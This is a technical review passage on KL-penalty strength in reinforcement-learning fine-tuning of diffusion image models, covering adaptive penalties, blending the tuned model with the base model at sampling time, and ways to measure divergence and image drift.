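Using the gate and the moving reference together clearly works better than using no penalty. At the same GenEval score, the combination recovers nearly two-thirds of the HPSv3 score and about 70% of the diversity that are lost without a penalty. No run tests the two separately. Adding the diversity term raises diversity above the base model's level. ImageReward is weaker evidence here because GARDO uses it to select which images to penalize.

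The comparison with a fixed penalty is less convincing. Penalizing 10% of images at β = 0.04 gives an average coefficient of 0.004, the value that Liu and colleagues used for every image in Flow-GRPO. The obvious baseline is therefore β = 0.004 on all images, but it is missing. The fixed run in the table uses 0.01 and doesn't divide the reward by its standard deviation. Under the pass/fail approximation, that makes its penalty five to six times as strong as Flow-GRPO's, so its slow learning is unsurprising. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 with its weaker penalty and longer training.

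The gap is smaller on text rendering. After 600 steps, GARDO reached a text-rendering score of 0.92 with an HPSv3 of 9.75, while the fixed run reached 0.86 with 9.89. After 1,400 steps, GARDO improved to 0.96, but its HPSv3 fell to 9.51. Because of this trade-off, the comparison needs a curve from several fixed coefficients. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses this design, with three coefficients for each of three methods: 0.03 to 0.04 for DRaFT with a KL penalty, 0.2 to 0.4 for DDPO with a KL penalty, and 2 to 4 for its own method.

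He and colleagues also applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, the GARDO run scored 0.95 on GenEval, compared with 0.72 for a run with a constant penalty (β = 0.04) on every image. The constant penalty again had ten times the average weight of the gated one. All the DiffusionNFT runs lost at least a third of the base model's diversity, including the GARDO run, which ended with a diversity score of 14.6.

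### Moving the reference model

GARDO replaces its reference with the current model whenever the measured KL exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps if it doesn't. The published algorithm copies the model outright, although Liu, He and Li's survey describes this as a moving average. The GARDO paper argues that a fixed reference increasingly holds training back, because the penalty grows as the model improves.

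Each reset also returns the measured KL to zero, even though the images are as far from the base model's as before. In the Gaussian example with β = 1, the first round of training moves the mean from 0 to 1, at a KL of 0.5 nats. If the reference is then reset to the new model, the next round moves the mean to 2, again at a measured KL of 0.5 nats. After four such rounds, the mean is 4 and the divergence from the base model is 8 nats, although the measured KL has never exceeded 0.5 nats. The gold reward has fallen back to its starting value.

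Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, derive the general result. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, the model after K rounds is

$$p_K(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{K\,r(x)/\beta}$$

so K rounds at β have the same solution as one round at β/K. Resetting the reference is therefore a hidden way of lowering β. A GARDO run of 2,000 steps contains around 20 rounds or more, and 20 complete rounds would turn a coefficient of 0.04 into 0.002. Actual rounds stop well before the optimum, so the decline is slower, but the rule sets no limit on it.

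The reset threshold of 0.0001 depends on whether the code averages or sums the KL over the 65,536 numbers of an encoded image. Averaging makes the threshold equivalent to 6.6 nats for one denoising step, while summing makes it 0.0001 nats, so resets would happen much more often. Combining resets with a target-KL controller would cause another problem, because each reset would make the controller lower β.

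He and colleagues trained on prompts with one to nine objects and tested with ten. The base model was right 1% of the time, the run with β = 0.01 27%, the unpenalized run 28%, and GARDO 38%. The researchers offer these results as evidence that a moving reference helps the model learn new abilities. But the unpenalized run has no reference to hold it back, so a moving reference can't explain why GARDO did better than that run. The diversity term is a plausible reason.

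Zhu and colleagues varied the speed of a moving reference. When the reference moved quickly, the model learned to render text sooner, but its KL from the base model became very unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. They therefore keep a second penalty for diverging from the frozen base model.

### Centered Reward Distillation: strength from the reward

The second penalty in Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) has a coefficient that grows with the reward. The main part of the method trains the model so that, among images for one prompt, differences in estimated log-probability match differences in reward. To this Zhu and colleagues add a velocity anchor with strength

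$$\hat\beta(x)=r_{\text{raw}}(x)\,\beta_{\text{init}},\qquad 0\le r_{\text{raw}}(x)\le 1$$

The KL penalty ranges from zero for an image that fails completely to its full value for one with full marks, the opposite of ADRPO's rule. The reasoning is that poor images need large corrections, while the model begins to exploit the proxy on high-scoring ones.

On GenEval, β_init is 0.08. CRD samples its training images without classifier-free guidance, and the base model scores only about 0.24 that way. The average coefficient therefore starts near 0.02 and reaches 0.074 at CRD's final score of 0.93. The rule acts as a schedule that raises the coefficient as the model improves.

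It also makes the result depend on where the reward's zero is set. With a constant β, adding the same number to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, but here it strengthens the penalty. GenEval has a natural zero, but for a preference score such as PickScore, someone has to choose which value counts as zero. On prompts where the model always fails, the penalty disappears.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rule with a constant coefficient of β_init. The adaptive version learned faster, and its sample images looked almost as good. But multiplying by a reward below 1 always reduces the penalty, and they also show that a smaller constant speeds up learning, so the faster learning could come entirely from a weaker penalty. A fair control would use a constant equal to the adaptive rule's average, perhaps 0.05 on GenEval.

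The final scores don't settle this either, because the full method includes several other changes. For example, the anchor is the base model with guidance at strength 4.5, while the model being trained samples without guidance. Early in training, this anchor improves the images by itself because it trains the model to imitate guidance. On GenEval, CRD scored 0.93, with an ImageReward of 0.98 on DrawBench, while Flow-GRPO with its constant penalty scored 0.95 and 1.03. On text rendering, both scored 0.92, with an ImageReward of 0.87 for CRD and 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. CRD did better on aesthetics, and Zhu and colleagues report that it converged much faster. Much of that speed probably comes from the regression-style training, which is also faster than Flow-GRPO in methods without an adaptive penalty.

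### Annealing and weighting by denoising step

The simplest schedule would change β according to the training step alone. Raising β from a low value would avoid the slow early progress that Liu and colleagues saw with a constant penalty. Lowering it gradually from a high value would, for an ideal optimizer, trace the whole frontier in a single run. Few controlled tests of either schedule exist for image generators. Even a run labelled "constant" may change the penalty's weight relative to the reward, if it divides the reward by a spread that changes during training.

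A penalty can also vary over the denoising steps of each image. DiverseGRPO, by Liu, He and Li, applies a stronger KL penalty to the early steps and relaxes it for the late ones, to stop all images for a prompt from converging on one composition. Annealed Importance Guidance, by Jena and colleagues, does something similar when sampling from a finished model.

Flow-GRPO's penalty already weights late steps up to 81 times as heavily as early ones, so extra weight on the early steps first has to cancel this imbalance. Whether a method weights early steps more heavily overall depends on the noise schedule as well as the multipliers in the coefficient schedule.

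DiverseGRPO increased a measure of semantic diversity by 13% to 18% at similar quality. Besides weighting the penalty by timestep, it groups the images for each prompt by content and gives a bonus to those in small groups, which rewards diversity directly. Attributing the gain to the timestep weighting would require runs with and without the bonus, and a comparison with a constant penalty tuned to reach the same reward.

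## Changing the strength at sampling time

Every point in a coefficient sweep needs its own training run. It is much cheaper to train one model and combine it with the base model during sampling. At each denoising step, both networks predict a velocity for the same noisy image, and the sampler follows

$$v_w=v_{\text{base}}+w\,(v_{\text{tuned}}-v_{\text{base}})$$

The blend weight w is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned one. Values in between weaken the effect of fine-tuning, and values above 1 exaggerate it. By varying w, a developer can plot a curve of reward against drift from a single fine-tuning run. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, describe blending as mathematically equivalent to changing the KL coefficient from β to β/w. The equivalence is exact in the Gaussian example but only approximate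 for most rewards.

### When blending matches another coefficient

For finished images, the equivalence is simple algebra. If the tuned model has reached the tilted distribution for β, then

$$p_{\beta/w}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{w\,r(x)/\beta}\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(x)^{1-w}\,p_\beta(x)^{w}$$

The base and tuned distributions thus determine the optimum for every other coefficient. But a diffusion model provides velocities for noisy images, not probabilities of finished ones, and mixing the two models' velocities doesn't in general produce that optimum.

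It does in the Gaussian example, where fine-tuning moves the mean from 0 to 1/β. Averaging the velocity over everything that could have produced a given noisy value yields

$$v_{\text{tuned}}-v_{\text{base}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{t}{(1-t)^2+t^2}$$

The difference is proportional to 1/β and is the same at every noisy value, so multiplying it by w gives exactly the velocity for β/w. A developer who had trained at β = 1 could set w = 2 to reach β = 0.5, where the gold reward peaks, without retraining.

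Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, derive the correction for a general reward. In the notation used here, it is

$$v_\beta-v_{\text{base}}=-\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

where the average covers the base-model images that the noisy image could have come from. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r|x_t]}{\beta}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r|x_t)}{2\beta^2}+\dots$$

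Moving from β to β/w should multiply the first term by w and the second by w², but blending multiplies both by w. The resulting error disappears if the variance is the same at every noisy image, as in the Gaussian example. It also shrinks late in sampling, when the noisy image almost determines the finished one. The largest errors are therefore likely to come early, when the composition forms. Cheng and colleagues bound the error and warn that their method might fail if β/w is very small.

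With the earlier pass/fail reward, the error from blending can vary widely between noisy images. If the model is tuned at β ≈ 0.41, blending with w = 2 doubles the correction everywhere. The exact correction would grow by only 14% at a noisy image with a 63% chance of success under the base model, but sixfold at one with a 1% chance. With w = 0.5, blending halves the correction, while the exact correction would shrink to 69% of its original size at the first image and 25% at the second. In this example, interpolating between the two models is safer than extrapolating beyond the tuned one.

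### Annealed Importance Guidance

In Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), Jena and colleagues change the blend weight during sampling, as t falls from 1 to 0. The sampler begins with the base model alone. At each later step, it evaluates both networks on the current noisy image and gives the tuned model a weight of (1−t)^p and the base model the rest. With p = 2, the tuned model's weight is 1% at t = 0.9, 25% halfway through, 49% at t = 0.3 and 100% at the end. A larger p keeps the base model's weight high for longer.

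AIG uses this order because noise makes different kinds of images hard to tell apart. Jena and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data clustered around −1 and 1. Sampling from a very noisy value can still reach either cluster, but sampling from a slightly noisy one stays in the nearer cluster. The base model therefore determines the composition, with as much variety as usual, and the tuned model then adds the details that raise the reward.

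AIG doesn't reproduce the effect of any single value of β. In the example with photographs and paintings, the tilted distribution for β = 1 contains 73% photographs. AIG would instead keep the split near the base model's half and half and improve the images within each style. This suits rewards for style but not for layout, because if the early steps have produced three wolves, the late ones are unlikely to add a fourth. Jena and colleagues assume that a high-reward image exists close to each base-model composition. They acknowledge that this may fail for counts and spatial relationships, and they saw little improvement in how well images matched their prompts.

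They compared AIG with the KL-trained models from their λ sweep, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, with two learned preference scores, PickScore and HPSv2, as rewards. They also tested LoRA scaling, a simpler alternative that multiplies the weights added in fine-tuning by a factor between 0 and 1. Both AIG and LoRA scaling used the models trained without a penalty. With PickScore, AIG had the best trade-off between reward and similarity to the base model's images on both generators. Its advantage was smaller with HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on PickScore but lost to it on HPSv2.

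The comparison probably makes AIG look better than it is. During training, the gradient of the KL penalty passed only through the last sampling step, although diversity depends more on the early steps. A penalty applied throughout sampling might have done better. Several of the measures also favour images that resemble the base model's, and AIG inherits the base model's compositions. But AIG also did best on PickScore by a measure that compares only how widely the images spread, and that result is harder to explain by resemblance to the base model.

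In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images. They preferred AIG to the unpenalized models for diversity and quality, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompts. The results held for both generators and both rewards. The study didn't include any KL-trained models, so it can't show whether people prefer AIG to a well-chosen KL penalty.

### Accuracy against retrained models

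Later methods keep the blend weight w constant, so they can be checked against models trained at β/w. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward at β = 0.1, using 25 prompts about coloured objects. They also trained separate models at other coefficients, including 0.5 and 0.05, which correspond to blend weights of 0.2 and 2. On 1,000 new prompts, the blends' average reward closely followed that of the separately trained models.

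The conditions were favourable because Cheng and colleagues chose a small prompt set on which training could converge, as the theory assumes. Matching the average reward also doesn't guarantee the same drift or diversity. In some cases, a blend with w above 1 corrected object colours that the retrained model got wrong. That is useful, but it also means the retrained model had fallen short of its own optimum and was an imperfect standard for judging the blend.

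*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check on SDXL, trained on preference data with Diffusion-DPO at six penalty strengths from 500 to 10,000. Diffusion-DPO uses its own convention for these values, so they aren't comparable with the coefficients above. With w between 0 and 1, a model trained with a weak penalty can approximate each of the models trained with a stronger one, which gives 15 pairs. The average PickScore error was 0.036 and the largest was 0.11, on a scale where Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores about 22.

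Those errors are small compared with the one or two points that fine-tuning can add. But the scores in the comparison had a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the average error was about a quarter of that. Blending is probably accurate enough to rule out a poor strength, but not always accurate enough to rank two similar ones.

Above w = 1, images eventually deteriorated, with artefacts like those of over-optimization. Manujith and colleagues suggest this may happen because the variance of the blended step stops being positive. But when both models use the same variance, as in the published theorem, the blended variance is the same for every w, so it can't stop being positive. The extrapolated prediction itself is a more likely cause.

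Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, object that both methods drop terms whose size is hard to estimate. They propose a training objective for which blending is exact. It scores each denoising step by the average reward of the images the base model would generate by continuing from there. That average is the first term of the expansion above, so the new objective omits the same higher-order terms. Blending reproduces the optimum of the new objective, but that optimum is generally not the tilted distribution.

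Another approach uses *Feynman–Kac correctors*, which give each sample a weight to compensate for the mismatch between the blended sampler and the intended distribution. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) extends them to general combinations of several diffusion models. These methods are exact in principle, but in practice they need many samples per prompt, and a few samples can end up with most of the weight.

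### Extrapolating from Flow-GRPO models

Jin and colleagues applied blending to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training, with 20 sampling steps. The text-rendering results show a trade-off with the aesthetic score:

| Blend weight *w* | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

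Going from the base model to the tuned one lowers the aesthetic score by 0.20 points and raises text accuracy by 0.343. Raising w from 1 to 2.8 lowers the aesthetic score by another 0.20 points but raises text accuracy by only 0.044. A user who cares about appearance could choose w = 0.4, which keeps about 70% of the accuracy gain with 60% of the aesthetic loss.

On GenEval, the score rose from 93.2% at w = 1 to 94.4% at w = 1.4, a modest gain given that the sampling error of each score is about half a point. Fine-tuning itself had its largest effect on layout, raising accuracy on spatial relationships from 23% for the base model to 94% at w = 1. AIG would probably lose much of that improvement by leaving the early steps to the base model, while a constant weight applies the learned correction from the start.

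For PickScore, w = 2.2 raised the score from 23.29 to 23.58 and left ImageReward almost unchanged, but Jin and colleagues didn't measure diversity here.

These experiments show that blending can be useful, but they don't test whether w = 2 matches a model trained at half the coefficient. Jin and colleagues compared blending with theory in one dimension, using data with two clusters and a linear reward, and found a close match. This is an easy case because the correction is almost exact within each cluster. They also acknowledge that the equivalence assumes the tuned model has reached the tilted distribution, and that GRPO has a different optimum.

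The interpretation fails in another of their experiments, which blended a DDPO model trained to make images that compress poorly. DDPO has no KL penalty, so β/w is zero for every blend weight w, yet changing w still changed the result. The compression ratio, which training had aimed to raise, was 1.35 at w = 1, 1.43 at w = 1.6 and 1.37 at w = 3. Lowering β cannot reduce the reward of an ideal model, so the fall at w = 3 comes from extrapolating too far.

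### The costs of blending

Running two networks at every step roughly doubles the sampling time. Cheng and colleagues measured 11.1 seconds per image when blending two tuned models, compared with 5.5 for one model. Ignoring hardware differences, the extra time for about 20,000 images would equal one of Jena and colleagues' 32-hour training runs. For heavy use, finding a good w by blending and then training a model at β/w may therefore take less time overall.

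When Cheng and colleagues blend models tuned on different rewards, they avoid most of the extra time by picking one model at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the blend weights. Generating an image this way takes 5.6 seconds. The same method could work between the base and tuned models for w between 0 and 1, but not for extrapolation, because a probability can't be negative. AIG could save time by switching abruptly from the base model to the tuned one, an option that Jena and colleagues leave for future work.

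A single network can also learn a range of trade-offs if it receives the desired one as an input. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) does this for several rewards. For each prompt, the training procedure samples random reward weights and generates a group of images with those weights as an extra input. It then computes a separate DiffusionNFT loss for each reward and adds the losses using the same weights. Normalizing each reward separately prevents one with a large numerical range from dominating. In image generation, image editing and video generation, the resulting model matched or beat separate models trained for fixed trade-offs.

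ParetoSlider's weights always add up to one, so its slider trades rewards against each other and doesn't change the KL coefficient. A network could in principle take the coefficient as an input in the same way. Training would then have to cover the whole range of coefficients, whereas blending works with an already trained model.

That dependence on one tuned model is also blending's main weakness, because blending scales whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes. Training at a lower β might lead the model to produce better kinds of images, while extrapolation can only exaggerate the changes already learned. With interpolation, if the tuned model never produces paintings, an exact mixture with any w above 0 contains none either, because the tuned model's zero probability makes the mixture's probability zero. AIG can still recover them because it starts with the base model alone.

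Interpolation is safer than extrapolation, so it makes sense to train one model at the smallest β worth considering and blend it back towards the base. However, Passaro and colleagues found the largest differences between seeds at the low end of the β range, so every point on the blended curve could depend on one unlucky run.

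## Measuring divergence when samplers differ

Comparing a blended model with a retrained one, or one training method with another, requires a measure of how far each has moved from the base model. Most training code logs a number called the KL, but this number depends on the sampler as well as the model, so plotting rewards from several papers against it can mislead.

### Why logged KL values cannot share an axis

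Flow-GRPO's per-step KL is the squared difference between the two networks' predictions, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the sampler. The KL has the same form for the general stochastic sampler in *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

If two models have an endpoint KL of 5 nats and each predicts the exact velocity for its own images, their path KL with small steps would be 5 at a = √2 and 7.9 at a = 0.7. Code that averages the 7.9 over ten steps would log about 0.79, and code that also averages over the 65,536 numbers of an encoded image would log 0.000012. A method that trains with a deterministic sampler has no finite path KL.

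Changing the noise schedule might change which method looks closer to the base model. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which introduces a policy-gradient method for flow models, plots the per-step KL separately for two schedules in six training setups. The new method stayed closer to the base model than its baseline in every case but one. The exception was a FLUX.2 model trained without guidance, where the new method had the higher KL after about epoch 500, but only under one schedule. Each schedule had its own training runs, so this reversal may come from a real difference between the models or from how the KL was measured, and the logs alone aren't enough to tell which.

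### Path KL and endpoint KL

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its final image times the probability of the route, given that image. Taking logarithms and averaging over the tuned model's trajectories splits the path KL in two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{paths})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\text{route}\,|\,x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\text{route}\,|\,x_0)\big)$$

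The last term is an average of KL divergences and can't be negative, so the path KL is at least the endpoint KL.

The gap between path KL and endpoint KL can be arbitrarily large. Let an "image" be a point in the plane, and let the base model's points form a round normal cloud. The tuned model uses the base velocity plus a swirl that, under the deterministic sampler, carries every point once around the origin between t = 1 and t = 0.5. Rotating a round cloud doesn't change it, so the two models have the same distribution of points at every moment, with or without added noise. Under the deterministic sampler, each seed also gives the same image as before, because the swirl makes a full turn. The endpoint KL is zero, but the path KL is 35 nats at a = √2, 55 nats at a = 0.7 and about 1,750 nats at a = 0.1.

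The gap persists even at a = √2 because the network predicts a swirl, while the exact velocity for its own images has none. Policy-gradient training doesn't make a network predict the exact velocity, so some of the path KL in a real run could be harmless in the same way.

The split also explains why the two divergences agree at the optimum under the memoryless schedule. The reward depends only on the final image, so changing the route to that image adds KL without increasing the reward. Passaro and colleagues show that the optimal fine-tuned process therefore keeps the base model's routes to each image, which makes the last term zero. With less noise, the two divergences generally differ because the starting noise partly determines the image.

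To see the size of the effect, suppose that in the earlier Gaussian example the starting noise and the final number have correlation ρ under the base sampler. If the penalty is the path KL, the optimal mean shift is (1 − ρ²)/β instead of 1/β, and the endpoint KL is 1 − ρ² times the path KL. At ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, the mean shifts by 0.75, the path KL is 0.375 nats, and the endpoint KL is 0.28 nats. At ρ = 1, the starting noise determines the final number, so any shift in the mean makes the path KL infinite.

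*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) replaces the endpoint KL with a path KL during training because the two agree at the optimum. According to the paper, the trained model can then be sampled with any noise schedule. Checkpoints from real runs have not reached the optimum, though, so their path KL is still an upper bound on the endpoint KL.

### Recomputing path KL under one sampler

One remedy is to recompute the path KL for every model under the same stochastic sampler instead of using the training logs. This works however a model was trained because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the same velocity network works with either a deterministic or a stochastic sampler.

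The calculation runs the tuned model with the chosen sampler. At each step it also evaluates the base network on the same noisy image and computes the KL between the two models' Gaussians, then adds up the results over all steps. This requires the weights of both models and takes roughly twice the usual sampling time. For results to be comparable, everyone has to use the same noise schedule, number of steps and guidance strength, and sum over the values in the encoded image instead of averaging them.

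For a given set of noisy images, changing *a* multiplies every model's path KL by the same factor, so it can't alone change how the models rank. Changing the schedule can change the ranking because it reweights the steps. At a = √2 the noise is very strong early on, so the sampler needs many steps. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about 40 steps to get stable images from a stochastic sampler, compared with 10 for a deterministic one. A path KL computed with ten very noisy steps might mostly compare how two models produce broken images.

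Even with enough steps, this measure still counts changes in the sampling path as divergence, so it would put the swirling model 35 nats from the base. It also runs each network on noisy images that it may never have seen in training, which is a particular concern for a model trained at a = 0.7 and measured at twice that noise.

### Velocity gaps at shared noised images

A second option needs no stochastic sampler. Take finished images, mix them with fresh noise at many values of t, and compare what the two networks predict. *RefMix* (2026) proves that, with the right time weight, this gives the endpoint KL exactly:

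$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\int_0^1\frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\|v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\|^2\,dt$$

where x_t is a noised image from the tuned model. In the Gaussian example the velocity gap is (1/β)·t/((1−t)² + t²), and the integral comes to 1/(2β²), as it should. Leaving out the weight gives 0.785/β², which is a different quantity and no longer in nats.

The theorem applies to the velocity that best fits each model's images, which can differ from the velocity the network predicts. The two should be close for methods that train by regression on the model's own images, but they may not be for a policy-gradient model, and the estimate for the swirling network is again 35 nats instead of zero. Fitting a new network to the tuned model's images would remove the discrepancy, but it would require another training run and introduce that run's errors.

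The result also depends on which model's images are noised. The formula uses images from the tuned model. If the images come from the base model instead, and the velocities are exact, the same calculation gives the KL in the opposite order, from base to tuned. Suppose the base model makes half photographs and half paintings, and the tuned model makes 99% photographs. The divergence is 0.64 nats on the tuned model's images, because that model rarely makes paintings, and 1.61 nats on the base model's images.

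For new faults the difference is reversed. If an artefact occurs in one in a million base images but in half the tuned images, the divergence is 6.2 nats when measured on tuned images and only 0.69 nats when measured on base images. A test on base images would show that good images had become half as common, but its sample would almost never contain the artefact.

Testing every model on the same fixed set of images from a third source, such as photographs, reduces the noise in comparisons between them. The result isn't a KL in either order, and it can miss lost styles and new artefacts if the set contains neither. During training, regression methods usually compute the anchor they log on images from a recent copy of the model, so the test images change over time.

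### Endpoint likelihoods through the deterministic sampler

The deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into one image, and one can run it backwards. This gives the density of a finished image *x*₀ by way of the noise *x*₁ it came from:

$$\log p(x_0)=\log \mathcal{N}(x_1;0,I)+\int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt$$

The integral accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the trajectory. Computing log-density this way for both models on the tuned model's images, then averaging the difference, estimates the endpoint KL between the distributions that users sample from. This method works for any velocity, including a guided one, and correctly gives zero for the swirl.

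Log-densities are hard to compute precisely enough for this comparison. The log-density of 65,536 standard normal numbers averages about −93,000 nats, so an error of one part in ten thousand is about 9 nats. In the earlier pass/fail example, an ideal model needed only 0.46 nats to reach a perfect score. Computing ∇·v exactly for so many numbers is impractical, and the usual estimate from random directions adds noise. Using the same directions and time steps for both models should cancel some of the error. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* calls endpoint densities unreliable for flow models, which seems right for small divergences.

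An estimate based on the flow-matching loss takes less compute. For a given image, it compares how well the two networks predict the velocity ε − x₀ from noised copies of that image. The better a network predicts it, the likelier the image is under that model. With the weight (1−t)/t, this loss gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood (the evidence lower bound, or ELBO), up to a constant that is the same for both models. The bound is tight for an exact network but can be far off for an inexact one, and the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the difference in log-likelihood. In the swirl example, the error is obvious because this method estimates the KL at −35 nats, and a KL can't be negative.

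Choi, Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different likelihood estimates, comparing the ELBO with Flow-GRPO's sum of log-probabilities over the sampling steps. With deterministic sampling, the ELBO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 about 4.7 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, but with stochastic sampling it was only 1.24 times as fast. On these numbers, most of the speedup comes from deterministic sampling, which takes less compute and which the ELBO makes possible, although Choi, Zhu and colleagues call the likelihood estimator the dominant factor.

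Their results don't show which estimator measures divergence best. They tried three time weights for the ELBO, each with either one random time per image or the whole range of times. Four of the six versions trained stably. The two that failed used the weight (1−t)/t, the only one of the three that makes the result a likelihood in nats. That weight is very large at small t, so a single random time gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over times didn't make training stable either. An evaluation can average over far more noise draws than a training step can, and a noisy evaluation doesn't destabilize training. But a loss with one of the stable weights isn't a KL estimate, however well it trains a model.

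### Measuring the images themselves

All the options so far need the weights of both models. Distances between sets of images can be computed from the images alone, so they work with any sampler and even with a model available only as a service. They aren't in nats, and each measures only part of the distribution.

**Fréchet distance.** An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features. The Fréchet distance compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in two sets:

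$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance depends only on the features' mean and covariance. For example, it is zero if one model's feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the other's follows a standard normal distribution.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This compares distances between sets with distances within them. In the version that Passaro and colleagues use as a training reward, with *x* from one model and *y* from the other,

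$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\|x-y\|^b-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|^b-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|y-y'\|^b,\qquad 0<b<2$$

It is zero only when the distributions are the same. With b = 1, its value for the pair above is 0.10. It can also work directly on encoded images, without a recognition network. With few samples, though, sampling error can easily hide a small but real difference.

**DreamSim diversity.** DreamSim is a perceptual distance fitted to human judgements of similarity, and it responds to layout and pose as well as to colour and texture. The diversity score is one minus the cosine similarity between the DreamSim features of two images for the same prompt, averaged over pairs. Near-identical images score close to zero. The score does not compare the images with the base model's, so a fine-tuned model can keep its diversity while making entirely different pictures from the base model.

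### Per-prompt drift

In their coefficient sweep, Passaro and colleagues measure drift as a Fréchet distance computed separately for each prompt. They pick 256 prompts at random from a test set. For each prompt, every model makes 64 images from the same 64 starting noises, at 512 × 512 pixels, with 20 steps and a guidance strength of 4.5. They compute the distance between the tuned model's 64 images and the base model's 64, then average over prompts. They do this once with features from Inception-v3, the network behind the standard Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and once with features from the newer DINOv2.

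The models in that sweep had drifts of 113 to 219 in Inception features, which would be dreadful as FID scores. Two differences from ordinary FID account for much of this:

- FID normally uses tens of thousands of images, but a covariance estimated from 64 images can have at most 63 directions with any spread, out of 2,048. Two independent sets from the same model mostly spread in different directions, so the distance between them is far from zero. If the features were spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions, it would be about 1.7 times their total variance. Real features are more concentrated, which lowers this floor but doesn't remove it.
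- FID pools all prompts. If fine-tuning shifts the features one way for half the prompts and the opposite way for the rest, the pooled mean stays put, while per-prompt drift counts both shifts in full.

Using the same starting noises makes the drift of an unchanged model exactly zero. It also means that drift depends on more than the distribution of images. A tuned model that produced the same distribution as the original, but assigned the images to different starting noises, would still have substantial drift.

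The values are therefore comparable only with others measured using the same protocol, with 64 images per prompt and the same features. The DINOv2 drifts of the same checkpoints range from 662 to 1,270, about six times as large, because the features are different. The choice of prompts matters just as much. With RAM's β at 2, the text-rendering model had a drift of 219 on text prompts but 131 on DrawBench. Its diversity was half the base model's on text prompts but only about a tenth lower than the base model's on DrawBench.

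When a model's training rewards diversity or closeness to the base model, Passaro and colleagues exclude any metric whose network is the same as, or closely related to, one used in that reward. Otherwise the model would be graded on a score it was trained on.

### Spectral Distance

Drift counts every change, including the ones that fine-tuning is for. If a reward asks for vivid illustrations and the base model makes muted photographs, a successful model has to drift. Jena and colleagues wanted a measure that would ignore such a shift and notice only a change in variety. Their Spectral Distance takes the covariance of the Inception features for each model, finds its eigenvalues λ (the variances along its main directions), sorts them by size and compares them:

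$$\sum_i\big(\lambda_i^{\text{tuned}}-\lambda_i^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

The mean doesn't enter at all, and neither do the directions in which the features vary. Suppose the base model's images vary in pose with a variance of 4 and in colour with a variance of 1. Three tuned models change this in different ways:

| Change from the base model | Fréchet distance | Spectral Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Colour shifts by 2, same variety | 4 | 0 |
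| Same average, all variances fall to a quarter | 1.25 | 9.56 |
| Variance of pose falls to 1, variance of colour rises to 4 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows show why the measure is useful, since the Fréchet distance is better for the collapsed model than for the one that only changed its colours. The last row shows that the measure is not enough on its own, because a model that has lost most of its poses gets a perfect score on it when its colours vary more. The measure also penalizes extra variety in the same way as lost variety.

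Jena and colleagues computed it on 40 complex prompts with 50 images each, using the same seeds for every model. They also propose a version that compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so that halving any eigenvalue counts equally, whatever its size. With 2,000 images and 2,048 features, at least 49 eigenvalues are zero and have no logarithm, so this version needs a rule for omitting or padding them.

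### Training with noise, sampling without it

The reward axis also depends on the sampler. Policy-gradient methods train with a stochastic sampler, but most users run the finished model with a deterministic one. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues call the resulting difference in average reward the reward gap. Their noise scale η is 0 for the deterministic sampler and 1 at the memoryless level, so for a flow model a = √2·η.

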